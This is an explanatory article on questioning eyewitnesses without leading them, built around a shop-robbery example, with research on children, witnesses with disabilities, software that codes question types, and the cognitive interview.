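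The College bases its preference for open questions on ten laboratory studies, in which open formats tended to produce more information, and more accurate information, than closed ones. It also cites six laboratory studies, all with students, which found that people were more accurate when they could choose how precise to be than when they had to give a specific answer. These counts overlap, so adding them up would overstate the amount of evidence. In the College's reference list, *Initial accounts* (2020), four of the five papers behind the guideline on uncertainty also appear under open questioning, and the 1997 experiment by Shaw, Garven and Wood supports three guidelines.

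When the witness stops, a neutral prompt may bring out more. The College suggests "Did anything else happen?" and "Is there more you can tell me?" Both are yes-or-no questions, but neither contains a detail the witness could adopt. If part of the account is unclear, the officer can ask the witness to rephrase it.

Another officer quoted by the College uses the call log to "narrow things down". This is a sensible way to work out whether there has been an offence, but the log also contains details that the officer might put into a leading question. Under the trainer's manual, which is stricter, the officer should not ask "Was it a red Honda?" even if another witness has reported a red car.

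The Institute treats closed questions as a normal supplement to open ones, while the manual reserves them for witnesses who do not respond to open questions or answer them vaguely. Each new topic should start with an open question. The manual is less consistent about which questions are leading. It classes "Did the perpetrator have a beard?" as merely closed and "Was the car red?" as leading, though both ask the witness to confirm a detail the questioner introduced. The College would presumably call both leading, since its example of a leading question is "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?"

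### Keeping reactions neutral

The College of Policing's *Non-leading approach to questioning* (2020) extends the rule against leading questions to everything the officer does while listening. It cites 20 studies of misleading questions, which on balance confirm that they can produce false reports. In five further laboratory experiments, witnesses who were led to think they had contradicted someone else changed their accounts, often for the worse, when questioned again later. An officer should therefore never tell a witness that another witness remembers the event differently.

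Small reactions can have a similar effect. The College discourages "Right" because it may suggest approval, and "Really?" because it may suggest doubt. Approval may make a witness surer of a mistake, and doubt may lead them to withdraw something true. Visible surprise carries the same risk. The College recommends staying silent during pauses, or making simple sounds instead of words. The officer can repeat back what the witness said to show that they heard it, as long as they do not seem to approve or disapprove. Any thanks should be for the witness's effort in general and come before or after the questioning.

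These distinctions are hard to maintain in a real conversation. The College's example of a neutral question, "OK, and how did he hit him?", begins with "OK", which could easily signal approval. Consistency probably matters more than the choice of word. An officer who murmurs "mm" only when the customer mentions headgear, rather than after every detail, reveals what the police are looking for.

Officers are also supposed to avoid confirming what they hear, which can conflict with building rapport. The practitioners interviewed by the College wanted witnesses to "feel believed". An officer can reconcile the two by being warm towards the person and neutral about the content. "Take your time" is fine at any point, but saying "That's really helpful" straight after the customer mentions a cap risks confirming that detail.

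### When the culprit is getting away

The College accepts that open questions are not always possible when a decision is urgent, and one of its officers would ask "direct closed questions" to establish whether police should be in pursuit. If the robber left ninety seconds ago, the customer might respond to an open invitation by describing what they came in to buy while the search area keeps growing.

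Urgency justifies narrow questions much more often than leading ones. "What was the person wearing?" takes no longer to ask than "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?", and the answer will usually be more useful to a patrol. A reasonable test for an urgent closed question is whether someone will act on the answer within the next few minutes and whether the wording hides what the officer expects to hear. "Which way did they go?" passes. So does "On foot or in a vehicle?", because the options cover nearly every possibility and neither sounds like the expected one. "What colour was the car?" passes only if the witness has already mentioned a car. A question about the robber's approximate age can wait until the witness has given a full account if nobody on patrol will use the answer.

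Weapons are the hardest subject to ask about because a wrong answer either way is dangerous. "Did they have a gun?" introduces an object the witness may not have seen, and officers who wrongly expect a gun may shoot an unarmed man. A safer first question is "What, if anything, did they have in their hands?" If the answer leaves any doubt, the officer should ask directly about weapons and accept the risk of suggestion, because colleagues are about to approach the person described.

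If a colleague is already holding a man two streets away and asks over the radio whether the robber wore a cap, the officer should still get the customer's own description before comparing it with the detained man. The Institute requires a documented description before a showup, along with a caution to the witness that the person they are about to see may or may not be the culprit.

After sending out the urgent information, the officer should return to the open invitation and ask the witness to describe the whole event from the beginning. The notes should show which details came from direct questions, so that a later reader does not mistake them for free recall.

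### Why police still ask for a description

The interview before a lineup has to include a description of the culprit, but describing a face can make a witness worse at recognising it. Psychologists call this *verbal overshadowing*. The effect is surprising because describing a face is a form of rehearsal, which usually strengthens memory. *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification* suggests that describing a face may direct attention to the wrong kind of information, because people describe a face by its distinctive features but recognise it as a whole. However, according to *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, describing a person sometimes helps later recognition and sometimes hinders it.

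Timing seems to matter a lot. In 2014, Alogna and colleagues at many laboratories repeated the original experiment, in which people watched a film of a bank robbery and then either described the robber or did an unrelated task. People who described the robber immediately after the film and saw a lineup about 20 minutes later were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him than people who had not described him. When people described him after the 20-minute delay, just before the lineup, they were 16 points less likely to pick him.

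A description given at the scene, days before a photo array, looks more like the 4-point case, though the experiment did not test delays that long. A showup a few minutes after the description looks more like the 16-point case. So does having a witness give a detailed description and look through police photographs shortly afterwards, a practice that *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* calls not unusual.

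Police still need the description to guide the search and choose fillers, and a court may need it to check whether the suspect resembled the person the witness first described. Taking a description at the scene probably does limited harm, because street descriptions are short. Alogna's participants spent five minutes describing one man, whereas the British body-camera recordings contained an average of 3.4 details per person. An officer can reduce the risk further by taking the description early and accepting whatever the witness offers about the face without pressing for the shape of the nose or chin.

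### Closing the interview

At the end of the interview, the officer tries to protect the witness's memory from other sources. The Institute says officers should instruct witnesses not to discuss details with other potential witnesses, and encourage them to avoid media coverage. The College of Policing, in *Advice on information exposure* (2020), asks officers only to "consider" explaining that other sources may affect the witness's recollection. If the witness cannot avoid these sources, they should note what they were. This is realistic for someone who works in the shop and will hear about the robbery all week, and the notes would help a later interviewer trace where a detail came from.

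Wells and colleagues also recommend telling witnesses not to try to identify the culprit online, Clarke reports in *Ending Eyewitness Memory Contamination*. A witness who scrolls through photographs of local men may later find one of the faces familiar and mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. Clarke describes an experiment in which people watched a mock crime, looked at 15 mugshots 90 minutes later and saw a lineup after two weeks. Neither the mugshots nor the lineup included the culprit. False identifications rose from 8% when the lineup contained only new faces to 20% when it included a face from the mugshots.

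### A model script

The script below is for the shop robbery, with the robber gone and the officer's camera running. If there is nobody to pursue, the officer can leave out the third and fourth lines. The script uses "man" and "him" on the assumption that the customer has already used those words.

| What the officer says | Why |
| --- | --- |
| "Are you hurt? Is anyone else hurt?" | Medical help comes before evidence, and a yes or no is enough to act on. |
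| "Could you come over here with me, away from the others?" | The customer should not hear other accounts before giving their own. |
| "Which way did they go? On foot or in a vehicle?" | Patrols need this now, and neither question suggests an answer. |
| "What, if anything, did they have in their hands? What were they wearing?" | Colleagues can prepare for a weapon and look for the clothing, though the officer has mentioned neither a gun nor a cap. |
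| "I'm Sam Reed. How are you doing? I'd like a short account now, and a colleague will go through the details later." | The customer learns what to expect, and the officer can notice shock or intoxication. |
| "I wasn't here, so I need to hear it from you. Tell me what you saw and heard yourself, not what anyone has told you." | People may defer to the police if they think the police already know what happened. |
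| "If you don't know something, just say so. Please don't guess." | A guess can look like a memory once it is in the notes. |
| "Tell me what happened, from the beginning." | The customer chooses what to report. The officer then stays quiet, even through pauses. |
| "Is there more you can tell me?" | This invites more detail without suggesting any. |
| "You mentioned a man at the till. Describe him for me." | The topic comes from the customer's account. The officer accepts a vague answer. |
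| "Where were you when you saw him? How well could you see him, and for roughly how long?" | Later praise for an identification could change how the customer remembers the view. |
| "Had you ever seen him before?" | The customer may be able to name him, or may know his face from somewhere else. |
| "Have you talked to anyone about this, or seen anything about it online? Did any of what you've told me come from there?" | Asking after the account avoids rehearsing someone else's version first. |
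| "I'll read back what I've got. Please correct anything that's wrong." | The officer uses the customer's own words, so that the check does not add new ones. |
| "Please don't discuss the details with the other witnesses, and try to avoid news and posts about it. Don't look for him online. If you do come across something, make a note of where." | Other accounts and faces can alter what the customer later reports or recognises. |
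| "If anything else comes back to you, however small, call this number. Thank you for your time." | People often remember more later. A drink can that the robber touched, for example, may carry fingerprints. The thanks are for the effort, not for any particular answer. |

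## Choosing follow-up questions and telling which ones lead

The model script fixes how an interview opens and closes, but the officer has to improvise many of the questions in between because they depend on what the witness has just said. Specialists who interview children sort these questions into finer categories than open and closed. Their scale is part of an interview protocol named after a US research agency, the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval* (Almeida, Lamb and Weisblatt, 2018) defines most of the question types, and the table below applies the scale to the shop robbery.

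| Type | Example | Proper use | Known risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation | "Tell me what happened." | At the start, and again when the witness runs out | Some witnesses say little, or leave out what seems trivial |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a jacket. Tell me more about the jacket." | To expand on something the witness has said, in the witness's own words | The officer chooses the topic and may neglect others |
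| Directive question | "What colour was the jacket?" | To get a missing detail about something the witness has mentioned | A witness who doesn't know may guess |
| Option-posing question | "Was the jacket open or zipped up?" | Late in the interview, or when someone must act on the answer at once | The witness can choose an answer without remembering anything, and the right option may be missing |
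| Suggestive question | "He had a cap on, didn't he?" | None in an ordinary interview | A yes may come from the officer and not from memory |

Both kinds of invitation are open questions, and option-posing questions are closed. Directive questions can be either. For example, "What was he wearing?" is fairly open, while "What colour was the jacket?" is closed.

Starting a question with "tell me" doesn't make it open. "Tell me where it happened" is a directive question, and "Tell me if it was dark" is a yes-or-no question. Henderson and colleagues called these "faux invitations" in 2020 and found they made up one in four "tell me" questions in interviews with children, according to Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon in *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony*.

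Most data on how well each question type works come from children. Almeida and colleagues had 59 children aged 6 to 15 take part in about 45 minutes of activities and interviewed them two weeks and two months later. A cued invitation brought an average of 18.6 correct details, an invitation 8.2, a directive question 7.2 and an option-posing question 2.0. Answers to both kinds of invitation were 87 to 88% accurate, and answers to option-posing questions were 74% accurate. Some of this difference comes from the order of the interview, because the interviewers began with invitations and then used narrower questions for whatever was still unclear or missing, which left the harder details to the narrower questions.

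### Three checks for a leading question

An officer about to ask a question, or a supervisor reading a transcript, can check it in three ways:

- Does the prompt contain a detail the witness has not given?
- Does it narrow the possible answers?
- Does it signal which answer is wanted?

A prompt is leading if it supplies a new detail or signals which answer the interviewer wants. One that only narrows the possible answers is closed, and it usually gets less information from the witness but doesn't push them toward a particular answer.

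One of the prompts the College of Policing recommends, "Did anything else happen?", fails only the second check, so it is closed but not leading. A tired witness can end the interview by answering "no". "What else happened?" makes that harder, but it implies that something else did happen.

"What colour was his hat?" is an ordinary directive question if the witness has already described a hat. If not, it presupposes a hat that the witness never mentioned, as Loftus's question about the sports car presupposed a barn. The same is true of "Tell me about the hat", even though that prompt is open-ended. Classifying either prompt requires knowing what the witness said earlier.

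Leading paraphrases are easy to miss because the officer seems only to be showing that they listened. Suppose the customer says, "He took some money and left," and the officer replies, "So he grabbed the money and ran." The officer has added speed and some violence. A customer who says "yeah" may be agreeing only with the outline, but the notes will record that the man ran. In *And Then He Hit Me* (2025), a study of real interviews, Røed, Baugerud and colleagues classed summaries and paraphrases as "facilitators", along with "I see" and "M-hmm". A coder who followed that rule without comparing the wording would miss the added "ran". Officers can avoid the problem by repeating the witness's exact words.

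Researchers, like the official guides, disagree about whether "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?" is leading. Røed and colleagues count any prompt that introduces new information as suggestive. Almeida and colleagues put such questions in a separate class, "focused/contaminating", if they don't imply a particular answer. In their experiment, children's answers to these questions were about 84% accurate, but every question concerned something that had really happened, so a child who simply agreed would have been right. On the first check, the cap question is leading. Even if the officer has no preference about the answer, the customer can't know that.

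A signal can also come from something other than the wording. "What was he wearing?" passes all three checks the first time, but if the officer asks it again right after the customer answers, the customer may conclude that the answer was wrong.

### A transcript, marked and repaired

In the invented interview below, the officer has already heard the radio message about a man in a baseball cap. The right-hand column keeps each good prompt and replaces the others.

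| Officer's prompt | Customer's answer | Type | Keep or replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Tell me what happened, from the beginning." | "A man came in and shouted at the cashier. He took some money and left." | Invitation | Keep |
| "You said he shouted. Tell me more about that." | "He was leaning over the counter. He kept saying 'open it'." | Cued invitation | Keep |
| "What was he wearing?" | "A dark jacket." | Directive | Keep |
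| "What colour was his hat?" | "Dark too, I think." | Suggestive: it assumes a hat | "Tell me more about the man." |
| "Was he tall or short?" | "Tall, I suppose." | Option-posing: it leaves out average height | "What height was he, roughly?" |
| "OK, so he grabbed the money and ran. Then what?" | "He ran off to the left." | Suggestive: "grabbed" and "ran" are the officer's words | "You said he took some money and left. Then what happened?" |
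| "Tell me if there was a car waiting." | "There was a car, yes." | Suggestive: it introduces a car | "How did he get away?" |
| "Where were you at the time?" | "By the fridges, about five metres away." | Directive | Keep |
| "He was on his own, wasn't he?" | "Yes, I think so." | Suggestive: "wasn't he?" asks for a yes | "Who, if anyone, was with him?" |
| "Did anything else happen?" | "No, that's it." | Option-posing in grammar, but it adds no detail | Keep |

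With ten prompts, each counts for 10%.

| Type | As asked | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation | 10% | 10% |
| Cued invitation | 10% | 30% |
| Directive | 20% | 50% |
| Option-posing | 20% | 10% |
| Suggestive | 40% | 0% |

After the original interview, the officer would probably broadcast a description of a tall man in a dark jacket and dark hat, alone, who ran left to a waiting car. The customer supplied the man, the jacket and the direction. The officer introduced the hat, the running, the car and the absence of an accomplice, and the customer chose "tall" from two words. Any of these details may be true, but no one can tell from the interview.

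The percentages understate the damage. If the officer had gone on to say, "You mentioned a dark hat. Tell me more about the hat," a coder would probably record a good example of a cued invitation, even though the officer had introduced the hat. A reviewer therefore has to count the question types and also trace each important detail back to whoever mentioned it first.

### How much weaker a led answer is

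We can express the loss as a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often witnesses would report a detail if it were true with how often they would if it were false. The percentages here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 50% of witnesses would volunteer the cap if the robber wore one, and 2% would volunteer a cap if he was bareheaded. The ratio is 50 ÷ 2 = 25. Now suppose the officer asks, "He had a cap on, didn't he?", and 80% say yes if he wore one and 25% if he didn't. The ratio falls to 80 ÷ 25 = 3.2.

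An investigator would multiply the ratio by the odds, before the witness spoke, that the robber wore a cap. If the chance was 20% based on the other evidence, those odds are 1 to 4. If the witness volunteers the cap, the odds rise to 25 to 4, a probability of 86%. If the witness only says yes to a leading question, they rise to 3.2 to 4, or 44%. The file would then record that the witness confirmed the cap, even though it is more likely than not that the robber wasn't wearing one.

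| What the witness does | If he wore a cap | If he didn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a cap, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers a cap | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| Says yes to the leading question | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 44% |
| Doesn't volunteer a cap, then says yes to the leading question | 30% | 23% | 1.3 | 25% |

The last row describes what often happens when an officer hears a free account that doesn't mention a cap and then asks about one. It assumes that everyone who volunteers a cap would also have said yes to the leading question, and that giving a free account first doesn't change the answers. Taking the volunteers out leaves 80 − 50 = 30% and 25 − 2 = 23%. A yes is then almost no evidence of a cap, because the witnesses who remember one best have already mentioned it.

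Officers understandably find leading questions productive. In this example, the questions raise the share of witnesses who report a real cap from 50% to 80%. A "no" can also be informative. On the same figures, it multiplies the odds of a bare head over a cap by 75 ÷ 20 = 3.75, whereas a witness's failure to mention a cap only about doubles them. But the officer can't choose which answer they will get, and a "yes" may alter what the witness later remembers.

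Real witnesses have produced ratios close to 3.2. In *Preschoolers' true and false reports* (Magnusson, Joleby and colleagues, 2021), "Pia the Pirate" visited preschools, and interviewers questioned 84 of the children, aged three to six, about a week later. Near the end, they asked whether anyone had taken a picture of the child, which someone had, and whether the child had seen a pink rabbit that the pirate supposedly showed them, which did not exist. Among children interviewed with the NICHD protocol, 82% said yes to the picture and 20% to the rabbit, a ratio of 4.0. Among those interviewed with a Norwegian method, the figures were 76% and 24%, a ratio of 3.2. The comparison is rough because the two questions differed in wording as well as in truth, and preschoolers agree more readily than most adults.

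### Young children

Very young witnesses often say little in reply to "Tell me what happened", so the NICHD protocol gives them practice first. The interviewer explains the rules and has the child rehearse saying "I don't know" and correcting a mistake. They talk about the child's interests, and then the child describes a recent, harmless event from beginning to end. The interviewer raises the event under investigation only after this practice, starting with invitations and moving on to cued invitations and directive questions. If the interviewer has to ask an option-posing question, they pair it with an open prompt. For example, if a child says yes to "Did you see a book?", the interviewer then says "Tell me more about the book."

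Raising the subject is the hard part. An officer in a shop that has just been robbed can ask "What happened?" and be understood, but a four-year-old in an interview room may not know which of last week's events the adult means.

Magnusson and colleagues interviewed another 45 preschoolers who had never met the pirate, again using either the NICHD protocol or the Norwegian method. Fourteen (31.1%) at first agreed that they had met him. Six took it back, most after one or two requests to describe everything that happened. Seven children, 15.6% of the whole group, went on to give more than 40 false details each, and one gave 185. The choice of protocol made no significant difference.

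These were recommended protocols, but the question that introduced the subject was "I heard that you met Pia the Pirate, do you remember that?" It supplies the event, asks for a yes or no and hints that the answer is yes, so it fails all three checks. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many children would invent a pirate after a truly open prompt. It does show that careful questioning afterwards only partly repairs a leading introduction. The open follow-ups prompted six children to withdraw their claims but drew long, convincing stories from seven others. Three of those seven described an adult dressed as the pirate at their preschool, which parents and teachers confirmed had not happened. An investigator who treats length and detail as signs of truth would have believed them.

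Open prompts also drew some false details from children who had met the pirate. Twelve of the 84 mentioned violence or weapons, such as the pirate stabbing someone, although the visit involved no aggression. Five of the twelve did so in response to invitations and six in response to directive questions. The children probably filled gaps with what they knew about pirates, as adult witnesses do with robberies.

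Trained police interviewers find it hard to wait for an open prompt to work. Røed and colleagues examined 131 Norwegian police interviews in which a preschooler reported abuse, and classified what the interviewer said just before the child's first report. It was a directive question in 49%, a suggestive one in 28% and an option-posing one in 14%. Only one child was answering an open prompt, which was the 110th prompt of that interview. All of these cases led to charges, but Røed and colleagues didn't know whether other evidence supported the children's reports, so the figures don't show how many of the reports that followed leading questions were false. They also don't show that open prompts fail with young children, because interviewers who rarely use open prompts will get few reports in response to them.

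### Witnesses with intellectual disabilities

Interviewers can usefully raise a subject in vague terms and add detail only if the witness doesn't recognise it. Brown, Lewis and Lamb (2015), in *Preserving the Past*, did this with 194 children, some with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities and some without, six months after a safety lesson at school. The first prompt mentioned only that some people had come to talk about safety. Later ones mentioned a gift, then a cut and a sticking plaster. Children who had not been interviewed before needed about three prompts on average. Each prompt makes the subject clearer but reveals something the child might have volunteered, so the interviewer has to record which prompts they used.

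Once the children were talking, every group answered invitations most accurately and became less accurate as the questions narrowed. Among those interviewed for the first time, the groups' average accuracy was 88 to 95% for invitations, 78 to 84% for cued invitations, 63 to 69% for directive questions and 53 to 63% for option-posing questions.

Children with moderate disabilities, whose estimated IQs were mostly between 40 and 55, gave more of their information in reply to directive questions than to any other type. An interviewer who avoided those questions would lose much of what these children could report, but about a third of the details they gave in reply would be wrong. The sensible course is to exhaust the open prompts first, then ask directive questions about things the child has mentioned, and mark those answers in the notes as less reliable.

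Suggestive questions did the most harm in this group. Brown and colleagues ended each interview with a set of suggestive questions, some suggesting true details and others false ones. Children with moderate disabilities answered 37% correctly, those with mild disabilities 49%, and children of the same age without disabilities 59%.

The experiment also gives some support for taking an early account. About half the children had been interviewed a week after the lesson. At six months they reported an average of 75 details with 80% accuracy, compared with 63 details and 74% accuracy for the others. They also did slightly better on the suggestive questions, even though their first interview had ended with suggestive questions too. This result is the opposite of retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, but these children heard no misleading summary between the two interviews.

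### Autistic witnesses

Autistic people often have difficulty with free recall, perhaps because "Tell me everything" gives no clue about where to start or what matters. A cued invitation tells the witness where to start without telling them what to say. Almeida and colleagues found that cued invitations drew far more correct details from autistic children than either open invitations or more specific, directive questions. The 27 autistic children among the 59 in the study gave fewer correct details than the others in response to an invitation (6.5 against 9.6), a cued invitation (14.1 against 22.2) and a directive question (5.1 against 9.6), but they were just as accurate.

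The interviewers did need more prompts with the autistic children, averaging 54 per child at two weeks, compared with 38 for the other children. They kept each prompt short and literal and allowed long pauses. An officer who hears a brief first answer from an autistic witness should therefore expect to need more cued invitations, and should not treat the brevity as a reason to start offering options.

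Evidence on autistic adults is less settled. Almeida and colleagues cite studies by Maras and Bowler in which autistic adults were less accurate than other adults in free recall. They also cite another study in which the difference disappeared when the researchers reinstated the physical context of the event.

All the autistic children in the experiment could speak fluently and had IQs of at least 90, and Brown and colleagues excluded autistic children from theirs, so neither experiment covers witnesses who are autistic and have an intellectual disability. There is some direct evidence for adults with intellectual disabilities, because the ten laboratory studies behind the College's preference for open questions included some adults with learning disabilities.

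### Software that codes the questions

Coding a transcript by hand takes between half an hour and several hours. Szojka and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to do it in less than a minute. They used 351,920 utterances that more than 50 assistants had coded over 15 years, taken from 1,435 interviews and 416 trials involving children in Los Angeles County. The model sorts each turn into one of four classes: invitations (including cued ones), wh- questions, option-posing questions and non-questions such as "uh-huh".

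The model agreed with the human coders on 95% of 52,354 utterances held back from training. Its kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Kappa matters because a program can agree with coders often by always choosing the most common category. An earlier system agreed with its coders 87% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.55, and it mistook 35% of closed questions for open ones.

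Szojka and colleagues then had two people recode the 2,360 disagreements without seeing the model's codes or the original coders'. The new codes matched the model 59% of the time and the original coders 38%. Correcting the human codes raised the agreement to 98%. That figure is a little high, because recoding only the disagreements can't lower the score, and any mistake the model had learned from its human coders wouldn't have shown up as a disagreement.

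So software can now sort questions by form about as well as trained people can. It is much less useful for finding leading questions, because this model has no class for suggestive questions and codes only the last question in a turn. Under those rules, the invented shop interview would score 30% invitations, 30% wh- questions and 40% option-posing questions. The question that assumed a hat would count as a wh- question. "OK, so he grabbed the money and ran. Then what?" would count as an invitation, because the model codes only "Then what?" The officer would look like an unusually good interviewer despite having supplied the hat, the running and the car, since the real interviews in the Los Angeles data contained only 9% invitations, or about 12% with the non-questions left out.

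General-purpose language models can follow instructions on what counts as leading, but they also need the earlier part of the interview. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (2025), Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to classify questions one at a time. It reached 85% accuracy, but it kept classifying yes-or-no questions as open until the researchers hid the category names, and they still had to add a keyword rule to catch the ones it missed. They left out suggestive questions because judging them often requires more context than the question itself.

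A newer system does include that context. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro ten-turn excerpts from research interviews and had it mark, among other things, questions that suggested an answer or contained an assumption. Across five measures, including leading questions, the model's agreement with the typical human rating was between 0.60 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect, while the human raters' agreement with each other was between 0.62 and 0.70. The model was roughly as consistent as a person on a judgement that people find difficult. The interviews were about subjects such as weight management and office work, so nobody yet knows whether it would do as well with witnesses. Ten turns would cover the whole shop interview, but in a longer one the model might see "Tell me more about the hat" without the earlier turn in which the officer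 first mentioned the hat.

A reviewer could do part of the check with a much simpler program that lists the nouns, verbs and adjectives the witness had not used before they appeared in a prompt. In the shop interview it would pick out "hat", "grabbed", "ran" and "car". It would also flag harmless words and miss "wasn't he?", so someone would still have to read the list alongside the transcript and, where there is a recording, listen for the tone.

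## The cognitive interview and what it adds

Avoiding leading questions keeps the officer's ideas out of an account, but it does little to help witnesses who can't recall everything they took in. The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in the early 1980s to help such witnesses. Investigators had already tried hypnosis for this purpose. *Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview* (Fisher and Geiselman, 1988) gives the reasons for seeking an alternative: many studies had found that hypnosis did not improve memory, some researchers had concluded that it could distort it, and several US states had restricted its use in court.

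They based the method on two principles. The first, *encoding specificity*, is that a cue works better the more elements it shares with the memory. The customer from the shop robbery may remember what the robber shouted only when thinking about the hum of the nearby fridges. The second is that several routes can lead to the same memory, so a different cue may retrieve a detail that the first one didn't. A customer who can't answer "What was he wearing?" may recall a torn sleeve when thinking about the hand that took the money.

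Geiselman and Fisher turned these principles into four instructions to give the witness at the start of the interview. An interviewer can give all of them without knowing anything about the event, which makes them useful for interviewers trying to avoid steering the witness.

### The four original aids

In *context reinstatement*, the interviewer asks the witness to think back to the surroundings, and to their feelings and thoughts at the time, before recalling the event. *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (Smith and Shaw, 2022), the official guidance for England and Wales, includes a sample instruction that begins "Put yourself back to the same place where you saw the assault." The interviewer then mentions, one at a time, where the witness was, how they felt, what they could hear and smell, and the people and objects around them. The instruction ends "Now tell me everything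 you can remember without leaving anything out." The witness thinks about each prompt in silence and speaks only at the end.

Smith and Shaw cite an experiment as evidence that context matters. People learned a list of words either on land or 20 feet underwater, and they recalled about 50% more when tested where they had learned it. Police can rarely take a witness back to the scene, which may have changed or may still contain forensic evidence, but Smith and Shaw report that mentally returning there can work as well.

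The prompts name kinds of things that nearly every event contains, such as sounds and people, and leave the witness to supply the details. An interviewer can easily spoil this by suggesting details. "Think about the man at the till" implies that there was a man, and even "What could you smell?" implies that there was a smell, so "What, if anything, could you smell?" is safer. Picturing a scene vividly also increases the risk of source confusion. If an officer has already mentioned a baseball cap, the customer may picture the robber wearing it. The instruction can also bring back the witness's fear, so Smith and Shaw want interviewers trained in what to do if the witness becomes upset.

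Interviewers use the *report everything* instruction to discourage witnesses from editing their accounts. In *It Takes Two* (Hudson, Satchell and Adams-Quackenbush, 2018), the interviewers' sample script asks for "every little detail you can remember", relevant or not, "but please don't guess". Witnesses need to hear this because long, detailed answers are bad manners in ordinary conversation. They may also assume that the police already know the obvious facts, or keep quiet about something they only half remember. Three characters of a number plate seem useless to the person who saw them, but another witness may have seen the rest. The instruction doesn't suggest any details that a witness could adopt, but a witness who wants to be helpful may start guessing.

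The *change the order* instruction comes after the witness has given a full account. The interviewer asks them to go through the event again from the end to the beginning, or backwards and forwards from the moment they remember best. People who tell a story forwards rely partly on their knowledge of how such events usually go, and may skip whatever doesn't fit, such as a robber stopping to put a fallen packet back on the shelf. Smith and Shaw cite research in which people who recalled an event forwards and then backwards gave more correct information than people who recalled it forwards twice, and most of the additional details were actions.

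Asking witnesses to recall an event in reverse order gives them no new information as long as the interviewer starts from a moment they have already described. But recalling events backwards is hard. The children Fisher and Geiselman studied skipped whole parts of the event, so the researchers suggest repeatedly asking, "What happened right before that?" Adults may think the interviewer is checking whether they are lying, so the interviewer should reassure them.

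*Change perspective* is the most doubtful of the four instructions. In its original form, the witness adopts the different viewpoints they had during the event, or those of other people who were there. But the customer by the fridges does not know what the cashier saw, and may guess while honestly trying to answer. Fisher and Geiselman found this problem when research assistants interviewed children aged 7 to 12 about a filmed robbery. The children's cognitive interviews contained 51 confabulations, 31 of which came directly from this instruction. Fisher and Geiselman recommended keeping it for adults.

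Smith and Shaw describe a narrower version, in which the witness keeps their own position but thinks about the event with a different interest. In their example, a secretary walking to work saw two men in what looked like a scuffle but was a murder. She could describe one man's hair only as blond, so the interviewer asked, "What could a hair stylist remember about his hair?" The question sends her back to her own memory, but it also implies that there was something for a stylist to notice. Smith and Shaw say that only well-trained interviewers should use the technique, and that they must tell witnesses to report only what they saw themselves.

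### The enhanced interview

Fisher and Geiselman then examined 11 recordings from the 1980s of robbery detectives in Metro-Dade, Florida, interviewing real witnesses. The detectives asked roughly three open questions per interview and soon interrupted the answers. They had served for an average of 10.5 years, so inexperience doesn't explain this. Memory aids can't help much if the officer interrupts after a few seconds, so the *enhanced cognitive interview* adds techniques for managing the conversation. Smith and Shaw divide the enhanced interview into four phases.

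In the opening phase, the interviewer gives their name, asks a few neutral questions and may invite the witness to describe something familiar, such as a recent holiday, without interruption. This puts the witness at ease and gives them practice at long answers. The interviewer can also note the typical length of the witness's sentences and keep questions about as long. *Interviewing in virtual environments* reports an experiment in which people gave fewer incorrect details when the interviewer had built rapport. The difference came mainly from the face-to-face interviews.

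The interviewer then hands control to the witness. Most people expect an official to ask a series of short questions, so they give a brief answer and wait for the next one. The interviewer might say, "You were there and I wasn't, so I'd like you to do most of the talking." According to Smith and Shaw, handing over control and the instruction to "report everything" would help in almost any interview.

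The next phase is free recall. The interviewer may use context reinstatement before the first attempt or save it for a second. They take brief notes, including the order in which the witness raises topics, because that order guides the questions.

In the questioning phase, the interviewer fits each question to what the witness is currently picturing. Smith and Shaw call this *witness-compatible questioning*, and an interviewer can't do it with a fixed list of questions. If the customer is picturing the robber leaning over the counter, the officer should ask about his face, voice and clothing before moving on to the street. Asking about the getaway first would make the customer abandon that image and rebuild it later.

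The interviewer uses a smaller version of context reinstatement to bring back an image. If the witness has mentioned a man with a knife, the interviewer asks them to concentrate on him, think of the moment when they had the best view, and report everything they can about him. The interviewer can then ask for another account that concentrates on sounds, or one given in a different order or from a different perspective. Varying the approach matters because simply asking the witness to try again produces little new information and can discourage them.

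The cognitive interview also includes prompts for details that people find hard to retrieve. A witness who has forgotten a name can consider whether it was common and how many syllables it had, then go through the alphabet to try to recall its first letter. An interviewer can ask whether the culprit's voice resembled anyone's, but must always ask why, because a witness who answers "Sean Connery" may not mean that the man had a Scottish accent. These prompts need care, since a witness can settle on a name because it fits the clues, or start to give the culprit features of the person he resembled.

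The interview closes much as a first account does, with the interviewer summarising it in the witness's own words, asking for corrections and giving a contact number. Smith and Shaw seem to let interviewers use their own words when summarising individual topics earlier in the interview, which risks leading paraphrases such as "ran" for "left".

Interviewers do not have to use every technique. Smith and Shaw advise using one well rather than all of them badly. The memory aids work only with cooperative witnesses and only for events, not for background facts such as how long two people have known each other.

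### What the trials found

Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues published the first test of the cognitive interview in *Enhancement of Eyewitness Memory* (1984) and called the method promising. In three laboratory experiments over the next two years or so, volunteers watched police training films of simulated violent crimes, and experienced law enforcement investigators then interviewed them face to face. The cognitive interview drew about 25 to 35% more information than a standard police interview, with no detectable increase in errors. *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime* (1986) describes four experiments from this period, which also compared the method with hypnosis.

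The experiment with children gives separate figures for errors and confabulations.

| Average per child | Cognitive interview | Standard interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct details | 37.1 | 30.7 |
| Errors | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Confabulations | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Accuracy, from these averages | 76% | 71% |

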